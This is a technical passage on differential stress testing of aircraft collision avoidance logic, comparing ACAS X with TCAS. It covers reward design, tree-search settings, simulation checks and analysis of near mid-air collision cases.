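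In recordings of real flights, the crews may already have been responding to TCAS. If a crew levelled off on a TCAS instruction, the recorded path is easier for any system tested on it. Kochenderfer and colleagues could not tell from the radar data which aircraft were responding to such instructions. Earlier teams had removed these responses by hand, which was impractical for hundreds of thousands of encounters. Kochenderfer's team expected little bias in the encounter model as a whole, since American pilots seldom responded, but a response could still make a test that replays a single recording too easy.

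Replays of real encounters may not reproduce what the old system did. Espindle and colleagues took 518 encounters near Boston in which TCAS had issued a resolution advisory (RA) telling the crew to adjust its vertical speed, and reran each one five times because the simulation included sensor noise. In 254 of them, the simulated TCAS never issued an RA. The simulation reproduced only about a quarter of the original RAs with the same type and roughly the same timing. The researchers had smoothed the radar tracks, and expected that adding small variations back would reproduce more of the RAs. Until it does, a new system may issue no alert in such a replay for the same reason the simulated TCAS issued none.

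Simulating an environment that reacts gives regulators the closest thing to what they want to know, but the results depend most on assumptions. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots react to RAs but not to traffic alerts, although a crew warned about nearby traffic is less likely to climb into it. The assumed reactions can change the size of the difference between systems. In the comparison of the two TCAS versions, the net gain from version 7.1 was about 16 times as large when one pilot ignored the RA as when both obeyed.

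Modeling pilot reactions differently for the two systems without good evidence creates a false difference between them. Testers have decades of data on how crews respond to TCAS and none for a new system. If a tester gives TCAS crews a measured delay of five seconds and guesses seven for ACAS X, an aircraft descending at 50 feet per second loses another 100 feet before the pilot acts, which is the entire vertical threshold for an NMAC. It is safer to use the same pilot model for both systems, vary it, and see which failures persist only in the new system.

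### Checks to run before the search

The most useful check is to run the baseline against itself. The tester puts TCAS in both copies, gives them the same thousands of random seed lists, and compares the likelihood, the failure flag and the miss distance at every second. Test platforms that vary from run to run even with a fixed seed need a statistical version of this check, but in a deterministic simulator the values should match exactly, and any mismatch is a bug. With two aircraft in each copy, the four running instances of TCAS may accidentally share memory. A component may read the computer's clock or use an unseeded random number generator. The reset at the start of an encounter may also leave something behind from the previous one, which a tester can find by running one list of seeds, then a different encounter, then the first list again.

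The check can't detect random numbers that fall out of step only after the runs separate, because two copies of TCAS always give the same advice and their runs never separate. Buffalo and colleagues describe a stronger check based on a placebo, a simulated vaccine that has no effect but uses up an extra random number for each recipient. Here, one TCAS copy would draw and discard a random number whenever it issues an RA. The results should still be identical, and if they aren't, the draws depend on one another. Passing doesn't prove that the draws are independent, because they may depend on one another in a part of the program that the placebo didn't affect.

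A tester can close most of that gap by logging the random number each pilot receives for each decision at each second in ordinary runs of ACAS X against TCAS. Wherever both copies made the same decision at the same second, the two logged numbers should match, even after the flight paths have separated.

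## Rewarding a difference in outcome

After both copies have run an encounter, the search program ranks the attempt against the others by its return, which is the sum of the rewards collected over the whole encounter. The program keeps the attempts with the highest returns, so a badly scaled reward can make it discard new-only failures that it has already simulated.

### The reward for one system

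In AST the simulator reports three values each second, and Lee and colleagues turn them into a reward like this:

- R_E, if an NMAC has occurred
- −d, if the encounter has ended without an NMAC
- log p, in every other second

R_E is a fixed bonus of zero or more. The miss distance d is the straight-line distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. p is the probability of what the pilots did in that second, and log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is 0 for an event that is certain and becomes more negative as the event gets rarer. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probabilities multiplied together. For example, three seconds with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 earn −2.3, −0.7 and −1.6, and their total of −4.6 is the logarithm of 0.01, the probability of all three together. So among attempts that end in an NMAC, the most probable one has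 the highest return.

Most early attempts end without an NMAC, so the miss distance guides the search. The −d term lets the program distinguish a pass at 300 feet from one at 3,000.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, define the underlying problem as finding the disturbances with the highest total log probability, subject to the system failing at the end. Under that constraint, no survival can outrank a failure. The reward only approximates the constraint. Suppose R_E is 0 and the pilots' manoeuvres in some NMAC have a total log probability of −150. A more ordinary flight with a total of −10 that passes at 110 feet scores −10 − 110 = −120, so the survival ranks higher than the failure.

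Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, write that R_E is generally 0. Zero is also the default in NASA's open-source stress-testing package, *AdaStress*, but its documentation recommends a bonus large enough to outweigh the penalty for the least likely disturbances the tester will accept. If a disturbance is normally distributed, the log probability of a value five standard deviations from the mean is 12.5 lower than that of the most likely value. Over 30 steps the difference adds up to 375, so a bonus of 375 allows a disturbance that extreme at every step if it leads to a failure.

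*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a failure 0 and subtracts a large constant from every survival, which ranks attempts exactly as a bonus of the same size for failure would. The constant is 10,000 for a controller that balances a pole on a cart and 100,000 for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. For ACAS X, the paper lists an infinite penalty and no miss distance, which satisfies the constraint but gives the program no signal that it is getting close to a failure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses the same form and makes both the constant and the weight on distance very large, so that the search finds a failure before it looks for a more probable one.

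### Five terms for two systems

For two systems, Lee and colleagues use the same quantities twice, with the subscript 1 for the ACAS X copy and 2 for the TCAS copy. The program receives the sum of five terms:

1. +R_E, if the ACAS X copy has an NMAC
2. −d₁, if the ACAS X copy ends without one
3. −R_E, if the TCAS copy has an NMAC
4. +d₂, if the TCAS copy ends without one
5. log p₁ + log p₂, in each second before the end

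A copy that has ended earns nothing more, so each of the first four terms counts at most once. Leaving out the likelihood term for now, the four possible outcomes have these returns:

| Outcome | From the ACAS X copy | From the TCAS copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-only failure | +R_E | +d₂ | R_E + d₂ |
| Both succeed | −d₁ | +d₂ | d₂ − d₁ |
| Both fail | +R_E | −R_E | 0 |
| Old-only failure | −d₁ | −R_E | −d₁ − R_E |

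*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes this as the ordinary AST reward for one agent and its negation for the other. That is right for the outcomes but not for the likelihood. Negating the whole reward of the TCAS copy would subtract log p₂, so the program would get a higher reward for making that copy's pilots behave less plausibly.

The order of the table looks sensible, with new-only failures at the top and old-only failures at the bottom, but the baseline terms also remove most of the guidance that d provides in AST. Until the two systems give different advice, d₁ equals d₂ and the total is 0, so a pass at 150 feet scores the same as a pass at 5,000. Until the program comes across an encounter in which the systems disagree, it learns nothing from the outcome terms, and the likelihood term favours ordinary flying.

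### A double success can outrank a new-only failure

Take two attempts from the same starting situation. On path A, ACAS X has an NMAC and TCAS keeps the aircraft 2,000 feet apart, which is just what the tester wants to find. On path B nobody is in danger. The aircraft pass 600 feet apart with ACAS X and 8,000 feet apart with TCAS. If d is in feet, the returns are:

A: R_E + 2,000

B: 8,000 − 600 = 7,400

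Path B has the higher reward unless R_E is more than 5,400. In a search on one system, a bonus of 0 is a problem only when a failure is very improbable, because the reward for surviving is always negative. In differential stress testing, that reward can be in the thousands because the formula has no upper limit on d₂.

Lee and colleagues list the number of steps, the number of attempts and the search algorithm's settings in the parameter tables of both papers, but not R_E. They looked for NMACs only among the ten attempts with the highest returns from each starting situation, so if R_E was small, ten harmless attempts like B could have pushed out a new-only failure. Nothing in the papers shows that this happened. Their program is open source, and anyone who reuses it should check the value of R_E before the first run.

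A safe value of R_E is easy to calculate. Both copies start from the same positions, and the aircraft's smallest separation during an encounter can't exceed their starting distance, so d₂ − d₁ is always less than that distance. For example, two aircraft flying head-on at 400 feet per second each, 40 seconds from meeting, start 32,000 feet apart. With any R_E above 32,000, every new-only failure then scores higher than every double success on the outcome terms alone.

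The bonus must also cover the likelihood term. NASA's figure of 12.5 per step, over 50 steps in two copies with one random disturbance each, adds 1,250, for a total of 33,250. NASA's example value of 375 only has to outweigh improbability, so it would be far too small here, where the bonus must also outweigh thousands of feet of baseline miss. A bonus of 33,250 is also much larger than the setting that controls how readily the search tries new branches, which Lee and colleagues fixed at 100, so a tester would have to tune the two together.

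### Feet against probability

Even a very large bonus doesn't help to rank new-only failures against one another, because they all receive it. Their ranking depends on d₂ and the likelihood of the manoeuvres.

Lee and colleagues give the probability density of each case they describe, including 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for two new-only failures of ACAS X. The first is more than a thousand trillion times as likely as the second, but their natural logarithms differ by 35. If d is in feet, 35 extra feet of baseline miss would offset this difference, or 70 feet if the manoeuvres in both copies became less likely by that factor. Both distances are smaller than the 76 feet that Stroeve gives for the combined altitude error of two aircraft.

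This is a deduction from the printed formula. Lee and colleagues don't state a unit for d or a weight on it, and a scale factor in the program would change the result. The two encounters also began from different situations, so the search never chose between them. You would expect to see a published case as improbable as 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ if the search gave likelihood little weight, but equally if no likelier new-only failure existed from that starting situation.

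The choice of unit therefore implicitly weights miss distance against log probability. In nautical miles (about 6,076 feet each), the return of path B is 1.2 instead of 7,400, and a gap of 35 in log probability would count as much as 35 nautical miles. A search using the same formula would then favor the most probable new-only failure and almost ignore how well TCAS did. It is better to set the weight deliberately. A tester who would accept a tenfold drop in probability for another 100 feet of baseline miss distance should multiply d₂, in feet, by 0.023, since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

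The term p has a similar problem. The simulator draws manoeuvres from continuous distributions, in which any exact value has a probability of zero, so Lee and colleagues use the probability density, which depends on the unit of the quantity. Converting a vertical rate from feet per second to feet per minute divides its density by 60, which lowers the logarithm by 4.1. This would not matter if every run had the same length, but a run that ends in an NMAC at second 40 leaves out 10 seconds of these terms. If each of the two pilots draws a vertical rate every second in each of the two copies, the change of unit alters the gap between that failure and a double success by 4 × 10 × 4.1, or about 164. By default, AdaStress scores each disturbance relative to its most likely value, so the unit cancels.

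### Whose likelihood should count

The formula adds log p₁ and log p₂, which gives the log probability of two independent events happening together. But the two runs are not independent. If they are identical for the first 25 seconds, the formula double-counts the pilots' manoeuvres in that time, because they happened only once.

One reason to leave out p₂ is that once airlines have switched to ACAS X, the TCAS run will never take place, so the risk to passengers depends only on p₁. But the search could then put the TCAS aircraft through any manoeuvre, however unlikely, without penalty. An encounter in which TCAS avoids a collision only because of a one-in-a-trillion turn doesn't show that ACAS X made anything worse.

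Scoring the attempt by the smaller of the two probabilities avoids both problems. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens alone, so this is an upper limit on the probability of the pair, and it doesn't count the shared part twice. Here is how the three rules rank two new-only failures with the same baseline miss:

| | p₁ | p₂ | Product (printed formula) | p₁ alone | Smaller of the two |
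|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure C | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Failure D | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹³ |

With p₁ alone, D scores a thousand times higher than C. C scores higher under the other two rules, narrowly with the product and by a factor of 10,000 with the smaller value. D may well be the bigger danger in service, but it is weaker evidence of a difference between the two systems because the baseline needed so much luck to succeed. The smaller value therefore suits a search meant to compare systems, while p₁ is the right number for estimating risk afterwards.

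A tester must also decide when the likelihood term stops. In the conference paper that introduced DAST, Lee and colleagues use one end time for the pair, and the term stops as soon as either copy has an NMAC. Their later article gives each copy its own end flag and treats the pair as running until both copies have ended. In these experiments, the outcome terms add up to the same total either way, because every copy without an NMAC runs the full 50 steps.

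The likelihood term, however, should keep penalizing manoeuvres in the surviving copy until that copy ends. If ACAS X has an NMAC at second 40 and the term stops there, the pilots in the TCAS copy can do anything for the last 10 seconds without reducing the return. The search could use those seconds for an unlikely swerve that prevents an NMAC in that copy. The penalty should be relative to the most likely manoeuvre, so that 10 seconds of ordinary flying is penalized very little.

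### Pilots who manoeuvre against the advisory

When Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, they added another term that strongly penalizes any attempt in which a pilot accelerates heavily against an RA. The simulated pilots obey a first RA only after a five-second delay, and the search controls how they fly until then.

If a pilot told to stay level instead pushes the aircraft down during those five seconds at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft is 100 feet lower and descending at 40 feet per second when the response begins. Levelling off at the same acceleration takes another five seconds and another 100 feet. Together, the two phases reduce separation by 200 feet, twice the vertical limit for an NMAC.

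When Lee and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS X alone, some NMACs had this pattern, although ACAS X resolved most such encounters and failed only when the manoeuvre was very aggressive. The ACAS X team already knew about the problem and wanted to see other kinds of failure. The penalty is a reasonable way to save computing time on a known problem, but it has two drawbacks.

Penalizing disobedience can bias the comparison, because whether a manoeuvre counts as disobedience depends on when the system issued its alert. Suppose a pilot starts a steep descent at second 20. If ACAS X issued an RA at second 19 against descending, the manoeuvre incurs the penalty. If it issues the same RA at second 21, the pilot is already descending, and the tester may not count the manoeuvre as disobedience. A prototype that alerts earlier would then look better in the search, partly because the penalty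 removes more of its failures.

The penalty also hides any failure in which the new system's advisories confuse pilots, as the old TCAS instruction to adjust vertical speed confused some of them.

Such knowledge is better put in the pilot model. The error is that the encounter model assigns the same probability to a steep descent whether or not an RA is in force. If the tester makes the descent less probable after an RA, log p lowers the return by an amount that reflects how unlikely the descent is, and an attempt with a disobedient pilot can still have the highest return if everything else about it is ordinary. This requires data on how pilots behave in the first seconds after an RA, whereas a penalty requires only a number. NASA also discourages custom additions to the reward, because a badly designed one can make learning unstable or keep the search from finding the most likely failure.

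### Three repairs

The simplest repair to the outcome terms is to cap the baseline's miss distance, so that the program receives the smaller of d₂ and some limit K. With K at 500 feet, path A earns R_E + 500 and path B earns 500 − 600, or −100, so path A ranks higher even if R_E is 0. A pass that isn't an NMAC always has a miss distance of at least 100 feet, so a new-only failure earns at least R_E + 100 and a double success earns at most 500 − 100, or 400. Every new-only failure is therefore guaranteed to outrank every double success if R_E exceeds 300, compared with 32,000 without the cap.

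The cap also guides the program towards danger again. If both systems pass at 5,000 feet, the total is 500 − 5,000, or −4,500, and if both pass at 600 feet it is −100. The second attempt scores higher because it is closer to a failure, even though the systems haven't disagreed yet.

With the limit, the tester no longer prefers a clear success of TCAS over an adequate one, so the limit has to mark what counts as adequate. Straight-line distance is a bad measure for this. Lee and colleagues chose it because it shrinks as the aircraft get closer and is smallest at an NMAC, but the second reason is only roughly true. Two aircraft 480 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically are in an NMAC at a straight-line distance of 488 feet, while a pass 110 feet directly overhead is much closer but is not an NMAC.

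The tester can match the definition of an NMAC by dividing the horizontal distance by 500 feet and the vertical distance by 100 feet, taking the larger result in each second, and then taking the smallest of these values over the encounter. The final value is below 1 exactly when there is an NMAC. A cap of 3 would mean 300 feet vertically or 1,500 feet horizontally. Since this measure has no unit, the tester must explicitly choose how much weight to give it relative to log probability.

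Taking the constraint literally means ranking every new-only failure ahead of everything else, and only then ranking by likelihood. Most search algorithms need a single number, so this requires a very large R_E. An extremely unlikely failure would then outrank any plausible encounter in which ACAS X came within 101 feet, so a tester should set a minimum likelihood for a failure to count. Whatever the reward, the program can also save every new-only failure it simulates to a separate list, to be sorted by likelihood later. This adds almost no work and would keep path A from being lost among ten versions of path B, but it doesn't direct the search towards such failures.

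Finally, the tester can reward the difference in how badly the two systems do, as Dennis and colleagues do with regret. The tester defines a severity, for instance 1 for an NMAC and otherwise a value that falls steadily from 1 at a distance of zero to 0 at 1,000 feet. The return is the severity with ACAS X minus the severity with TCAS. The table adds path E, the earlier example of an upgrade that cuts the distance from 900 feet to 150 without causing a failure. It sets R_E to 0 throughout and leaves likelihood out of the scores.

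| | ACAS X | TCAS | Printed formula | Cap at 500 feet | Difference in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | NMAC | 2,000 feet | 2,000 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Path B | 600 feet | 8,000 feet | 7,400 | −100 | 0.4 |
| Path E | 150 feet | 900 feet | 750 | 350 | 0.75 |

The printed formula ranks path E last, behind the harmless path B. The difference in severity also handles borderline cases sensibly. A new-only failure in which TCAS itself passed at only 150 feet scores 0.15, well below path E. However, with this reward the search may return near misses and no failures, and someone has to justify treating a pass at 500 feet as half as bad as an NMAC.

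A severity scale made for one system may also work badly on another. Moss and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's route. To rank severe failures above mild ones, they multiplied the whole score, log p − d, by 100 whenever a failure occurred. In the aircraft encounters here, an NMAC with a log probability of −40 and a distance of 90 feet would score −130, and multiplying by 100 would make that −13,000. The search would then avoid the failures it is supposed to find. Moss and colleagues warn that their reward may not suit other problems.

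## Searching two simulators at once

The reward ranks an attempt after it has run, but the search program also has to choose which seeds to try next. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It samples at random at first, then more often reuses the opening seeds of attempts that have scored well.

### Growing a tree of seeds

The program builds a separate tree for each starting situation, with that situation as the root. Each branch from the root is a seed that the program has tried for the first second. The branch leads to a node, whose branches are the seeds tried for the next second, and so on. Each node therefore corresponds to a list of seeds, the ones on the path from the root to that node.

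For each node the program stores the number of visits. For each seed at the node it stores the number of tries and the average return from that second onwards. One attempt goes like this:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program either draws a new seed or reuses one from the current node, and both simulators move forward one second. This repeats until the attempt leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: the program adds one node at the point where the attempt left the tree.
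3. Rollout: from there to the end of the encounter, the program draws a random seed every second.
4. Update: the program adds the result to the averages of the seeds it used inside the tree.

If the program drew a new seed on every visit, it would never try any seed twice and could not learn which ones are promising. A rule called progressive widening prevents this. The program draws a new seed only if the node has fewer than k × N^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node. Otherwise it reuses the seed with the highest value of

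average return + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that seed. The second term is a bonus for seeds that it has rarely tried. With c = 100 and 100 visits to the node, a seed with 4 tries gets a bonus of 107 and a seed with 25 tries gets 43. The program therefore picks the less tried seed unless its average return is more than 64 lower.

The best attempt usually ends in a rollout, and the tree doesn't store the seeds of rollouts, so the program separately records the full list of seeds for each of its best attempts (the top ten, in the comparison with TCAS).

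### Mostly random flying

Lee and colleagues gave each starting situation 3,000 attempts of up to 50 seconds, with c = 100, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. Moss and colleagues used k = 10 and α = 0.3 in their test of route-prediction software. The two settings allow very different numbers of seeds per node:

| Visits to the node | Seeds with k = 0.5, α = 0.85 | Seeds with k = 10, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
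| 100 | about 25 | about 40 |
| 1,000 | about 180 | about 80 |
| 3,000 | about 450 | about 110 |

With Lee and colleagues' settings, the root ends up with about 450 seeds, each tried fewer than seven times on average. If the attempts are spread evenly, the tree is only about four levels deep, so it covers about four seconds of a 50-second encounter.

The program tries seeds with high returns more often, so the attempts won't be spread evenly. In the most uneven case, every attempt follows the same sequence of seeds until it has to draw a new one. That sequence would reach about 25 seconds into the encounter, but the average attempt would still leave the tree after about six seconds. The rest of each attempt is a random rollout, which is ordinary sampling from the encounter model. The search therefore mostly controls the opening seconds, often before either system has issued an RA.

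A tester could steer more of the encounter by using each seed for five seconds instead of one, so that a tree four levels deep would cover 20 seconds. But if the two copies get out of step in their random numbers, they stay that way for up to five seconds, unless each pilot has a separate source of numbers. Moss and colleagues instead made the rollouts less random by inserting the best seed found so far halfway through each one. This suits their simulator, where a seed always produces the same waypoint relative to the last one, but in an aircraft encounter the same seed can produce a different manoeuvre when the aircraft are in a different state.

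The constant c has to match the scale of the rewards. At the root, the bonus for a seed tried once never exceeds about 283. If the tester sets R_E to 33,250, the safe value for the printed formula, one new-only failure in seven attempts raises a seed's average by 4,750 from R_E alone. The bonuses are then too small to bring the program back to the other seeds, so it will keep returning to the first seed that produced a failure. The tester can raise c in proportion, or cap the baseline's miss distance so that a much smaller R_E is enough.

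Averages can also mislead the program. Suppose one seed led to six passes at 3,000 feet and one NMAC, and another led to seven passes at 1,000 feet. In a search on one system with R_E at 0 and likelihood left out, the averages are about −2,600 and −1,000, so the program favors the second seed, which has never produced a failure. The program still records the NMAC as the best attempt, but it may search little for a more likely version of it.

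### What the search costs

Lee and colleagues report three hours per starting situation, so all 2,700 situations took 8,100 processor-hours, or about 11 months on one processor. The 3,000 attempts for each situation simulate up to 300,000 seconds across the two copies, or about 0.04 seconds of computing for each simulated second. The searches are independent, so 100 processors could finish them in three and a half days.

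The computing time grows in proportion to the number of attempts and the length of the encounter. A simulator that takes one second of computing per simulated second would need about 83 hours for each starting situation, so a tester would have to use a faster method or make far fewer attempts.

### Random sampling with both systems

The simplest alternative is to draw encounters at random, run both systems in each, and keep the cases where only the new system fails. The published evidence against this method comes from searches on one system. Lee and colleagues found that tree search beat random sampling, which produced no near mid-air collisions (NMACs), but they tested only ACAS X. They ran both methods on a laptop for the same time rather than for the same number of attempts, because tree search has some computational overhead.

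Moss and colleagues also tested one system. In 5,000 runs, tree search found 4,394 failures, random sampling found 5, and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the best results so far, found 24. But once tree search finds a failure, it keeps returning to it to look for a more likely version, so many of the 4,394 differ only slightly. The number of runs to the first failure is a fairer measure, and the gap there was much smaller. Tree search first found a failure on run 61 and random sampling on run 128.

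These results may not carry over to two systems. Lee and colleagues argue that random sampling does even worse there, because cases where only the new system fails are rarer than cases where it fails at all. But tree search also loses much of its guidance, because the outcome terms in the reward, as printed, cancel until the systems disagree. Nobody has published a test of which effect is larger.

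Random sampling can also draw a new starting situation for every run, an advantage the laptop test didn't measure. In the simulations that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X had an NMAC in about 174 of every million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model. At that rate, 8.1 million random encounters, as many as the differential search made attempts, would give about 1,400 ACAS X NMACs. If one in fifty were new-only, that would be 28, the same number the search returned. The rate comes from a different simulation setup and may be too high for the one used in the differential search. Still, random sampling is worth trying first when the simulator is fast, especially since it also shows how often each type of failure occurs.

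### Search first, replay afterwards

Another option is to run AST on the new system alone and then rerun each failure with the old one, using the same seeds. This takes about half as much computation as a joint search, since TCAS runs only once for each failure.

Judging by the published numbers, this would probably have been a strong competitor to the joint search. AST found an NMAC in 18 of 100 starting situations with ACAS X alone, and the joint search found NMACs in 10 of 2,700. In 8,100 hours, AST could search 5,400 starting situations and, at the same 18 percent rate, find about 970 failures. It would match the joint search if only one in 97 of these were new-only. The comparison favors AST, because AST ran on an earlier prototype and without the penalty for pilots who manoeuvre against an RA. If these differences cut the rate from 18 percent to 2 percent, one in 11 failures would have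 to be new-only to match the joint search.

Search-then-replay wastes effort when the most likely failures defeat both systems. Suppose a starting situation has a shared failure with log probability −20 and a new-only failure with log probability −30. AST scores them R_E − 20 and R_E − 30, so it concentrates on the shared failure, which the replay then discards. In a joint search, the shared failure gets nothing from the outcome terms, while the new-only failure gets R_E + d₂. If R_E is large enough, the new-only failure scores higher. Calò and colleagues' sequential search for avoidable collisions failed in much the same way.

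Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, make the same argument for updates to self-driving software. They point out that testing each version separately may find severe faults in both but doesn't look for tests on which the versions differ. Their method scores each test by how differently the two versions break an expected rule, for instance that the car should slow down when visibility drops. It found a larger number of distinct severe differences than the search methods they compared it with. The score counts improvements as well as regressions, so a tester has to separate the two afterwards. Their search starts near failures found in earlier testing, whereas Lee and colleagues' program starts each tree from scratch.

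A tester can make search-then-replay less wasteful by saving and replaying every failure that AST finds. If 100 of 3,000 attempts fail, replaying them adds about 3 percent more simulation runs. This helps less if the 100 are near copies of one another, as many of Moss and colleagues' failures were, because TCAS will probably succeed in all of them or fail in all of them. A sensible first step is to try this on a few dozen starting situations and count how often TCAS also fails. If it nearly always does, the joint search is worth the extra computation.

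Joint search also runs TCAS unnecessarily when the aircraft under ACAS X pass thousands of feet apart, which rules out a new-only failure. The seeds don't depend on what the simulators return during an attempt, so the program could run ACAS X first and run TCAS only if ACAS X came close to an NMAC. For the other attempts, it could assign TCAS the capped miss distance and leave out its likelihood term. If close passes are rare, this would take about as much computation as AST.

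### Training one adversary for many situations

Tree search starts from scratch in each starting situation. A tester can instead train one neural network to act as the adversary in all of them. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a network to steer two ships into a third that carried a collision avoidance system. The network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. Training took more than five days on 64 processor cores, or about 8,300 core-hours, which is roughly the computing time of the whole search on ACAS X and TCAS.

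The researchers then replaced the avoidance system, which turned to starboard, with a version that turned to port, and the collision rate fell to 19 percent. Most of the apparent difference in safety came from training the adversary against only the starboard version. After they trained the adversary further, with each episode using one of the two versions at random, it caused collisions in 55 percent of situations with either version.

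The same bias affects search-then-replay, because the search times its manoeuvres against ACAS X only. Joint search doesn't remove the bias, because it also rewards disturbances that exploit weaknesses in only one of the systems. Running the search again with the two systems swapped, as Lee and colleagues did, at least shows whether it finds failures unique to the old system just as easily.

### Using cheap runs to choose expensive ones

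Sometimes running the new system thousands of times is impractical, for instance because it is a physical robot. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses many runs of one system to choose a few tests of a related system that is harder to run. In one experiment, the method used runs of a simulated robot to choose tests for a real four-legged robot with a different controller. It ran 30 tests on the real robot, the first 10 chosen at random.

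The method trains a model on the results so far from the slower simulator and uses it to predict the risk of new scenarios. It then corrects each prediction with runs of similar scenarios in the faster simulator, giving these runs more weight the more closely their results track the model's predictions. From the scenarios with high predicted risk, it picks ones that differ from those already tested. Across driving, robot arm and walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random choice and other selection methods.

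The gain depends on how closely the two systems are related. For a given number of predictions, the low-compute runs can reduce the variance of the risk estimate by at most the square of the correlation between their results and the predictions. In a driving task, the correlation was about 0.15, so the maximum reduction was about 2 percent. The method chose tests that failed 32 percent of the time, against 23 percent for random choice. When it ignored the low-compute runs, the failure rate was slightly higher, at 35 percent, but the failures covered a narrower range of scenarios. In a test of a car's vision system, the correlation was about 0.5, so the maximum reduction was about 25 percent. With the low-compute runs, 24 percent of the chosen tests were failures, compared with 14 percent when the same number of extra model predictions replaced those runs.

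Parashar and colleagues look for failures of the high-fidelity system, whether or not the low-fidelity one also fails. They use the low-fidelity results only to help choose tests, so an encounter where both fail counts as a success, although a differential search would discard it. Their approach could still reduce the computation a differential search needs. A tester could run the old and new systems in a low-fidelity simulator, then use the high-fidelity simulator only for scenarios where they disagree. This would miss any failure unique to the new system that the low-fidelity simulator can't reproduce, so some high-fidelity runs should go to scenarios where the low-fidelity runs agree.

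## What the searches found in ACAS X and in TCAS

Lee and colleagues ran the joint search twice, once with ACAS X as the system under test and TCAS as the baseline, and once with the roles reversed. They compared version 0.10.3 of the ACAS Xa prototype with version 7.1 of TCAS II, the system airliners carry. As before, both aircraft in each simulator copy had the same system, and the sensors were noise-free. Pilots always obeyed the first RA after five seconds and any later one after three, following the earlier RA in the meantime. They kept turning and changing speed at random throughout, because RAs govern only vertical movement.

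Each search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each, 27,000 in all. A path is one full sequence of seeds and the encounter it produces. An NMAC occurred in 28 paths from 10 situations with ACAS X under test, and in 39 paths from 22 situations with TCAS under test. Lee and colleagues describe three of the ACAS X failures and four of the TCAS failures in detail.

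### Three failures of ACAS X

The plots in the conference paper by Lee and colleagues show the RAs that each aircraft received under each system, with rates in feet per minute.

| Encounter | Aircraft | ACAS X | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast vertical closure | 1 | Do not descend, then climb at 1,500 | None |
| | 2 | Do not climb, then descend at 1,500 | None |
| Fast climb with a turn | 1 | Climb at 1,500, then 2,500 | Climb at 1,500, then 2,500, then do not descend |
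| | 2 | Do not climb, then descend at 1,500 | Descend at 1,500, then 2,500, then do not climb |
| Turning only | 1 | Climb at 1,500 | Descend at 1,500, then 2,500, then do not climb |
| | 2 | Descend at 1,500 | Climb at 1,500, then do not descend |

In the fast vertical closure, the encounter described at the outset, the aircraft cross in altitude before they can level off, and ACAS X then strengthens both RAs in their original directions. Aircraft 2 first turns away, then turns towards the other aircraft at 8 seconds, and ACAS X issues its first RAs shortly afterwards. The vertical gap closes by 140 feet every second and levelling off uses up about 1,300 feet, so the RAs had to come at least nine seconds before the aircraft would have reached the same altitude, but they came later than that.

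Lee and colleagues attribute this failure to late alerting, but TCAS succeeded without alerting at all. An earlier RA from ACAS X would probably have prevented the NMAC, but so would issuing no RA or reversing the RA once the aircraft had crossed.

The designers of ACAS X had deliberately made reversals rare. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes a first version of the logic that reversed nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still didn't resolve the conflict. The designers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite, and the tuned logic reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. This may be why ACAS X strengthened its RAs in the fast vertical closure instead of reversing them. A tester could check this by rerunning the same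 seeds with a lower reversal penalty.

The timing explanation fits the fast climb much better. Aircraft 1 flies roughly straight and level while aircraft 2 turns and climbs at more than 80 feet per second, and the NMAC occurs at 45 seconds. TCAS sent RAs to both aircraft earlier than ACAS X did. Its first RA to aircraft 2 was also stronger, calling for a descent and not just an end to the climb. But stopping a climb of 80 feet per second at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity takes ten seconds, and during that time the simulated pilot flies the same path under either instruction. An RA 12 seconds before closest approach leaves seven seconds of braking, which puts aircraft 2 about 200 feet lower than if it had kept climbing. An RA 15 seconds before leaves ten seconds of braking and puts it 400 feet lower.

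In the third encounter, the aircraft start out heading away from each other but turning towards each other. At 25 seconds both turn more tightly, and the time left before they meet drops quickly. At 31 seconds, nine seconds before the NMAC, ACAS X issues RAs telling the aircraft to cross in altitude. The five-second delay leaves four seconds to manoeuvre. If both aircraft were level, each could move about 60 feet in that time, for a combined 120 feet. A crossing has to close the existing gap and then open at least 100 feet on the other side, so it could only have worked if the aircraft were already less than 20 feet apart in altitude.

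Lee and colleagues attribute TCAS's success here to its earlier RAs. But TCAS also sent each aircraft in the opposite direction from ACAS X, aircraft 1 down and aircraft 2 up. A system that decides earlier has more directions to choose from, but an engineer would want to know whether ACAS X would have chosen the same crossing with five more seconds.

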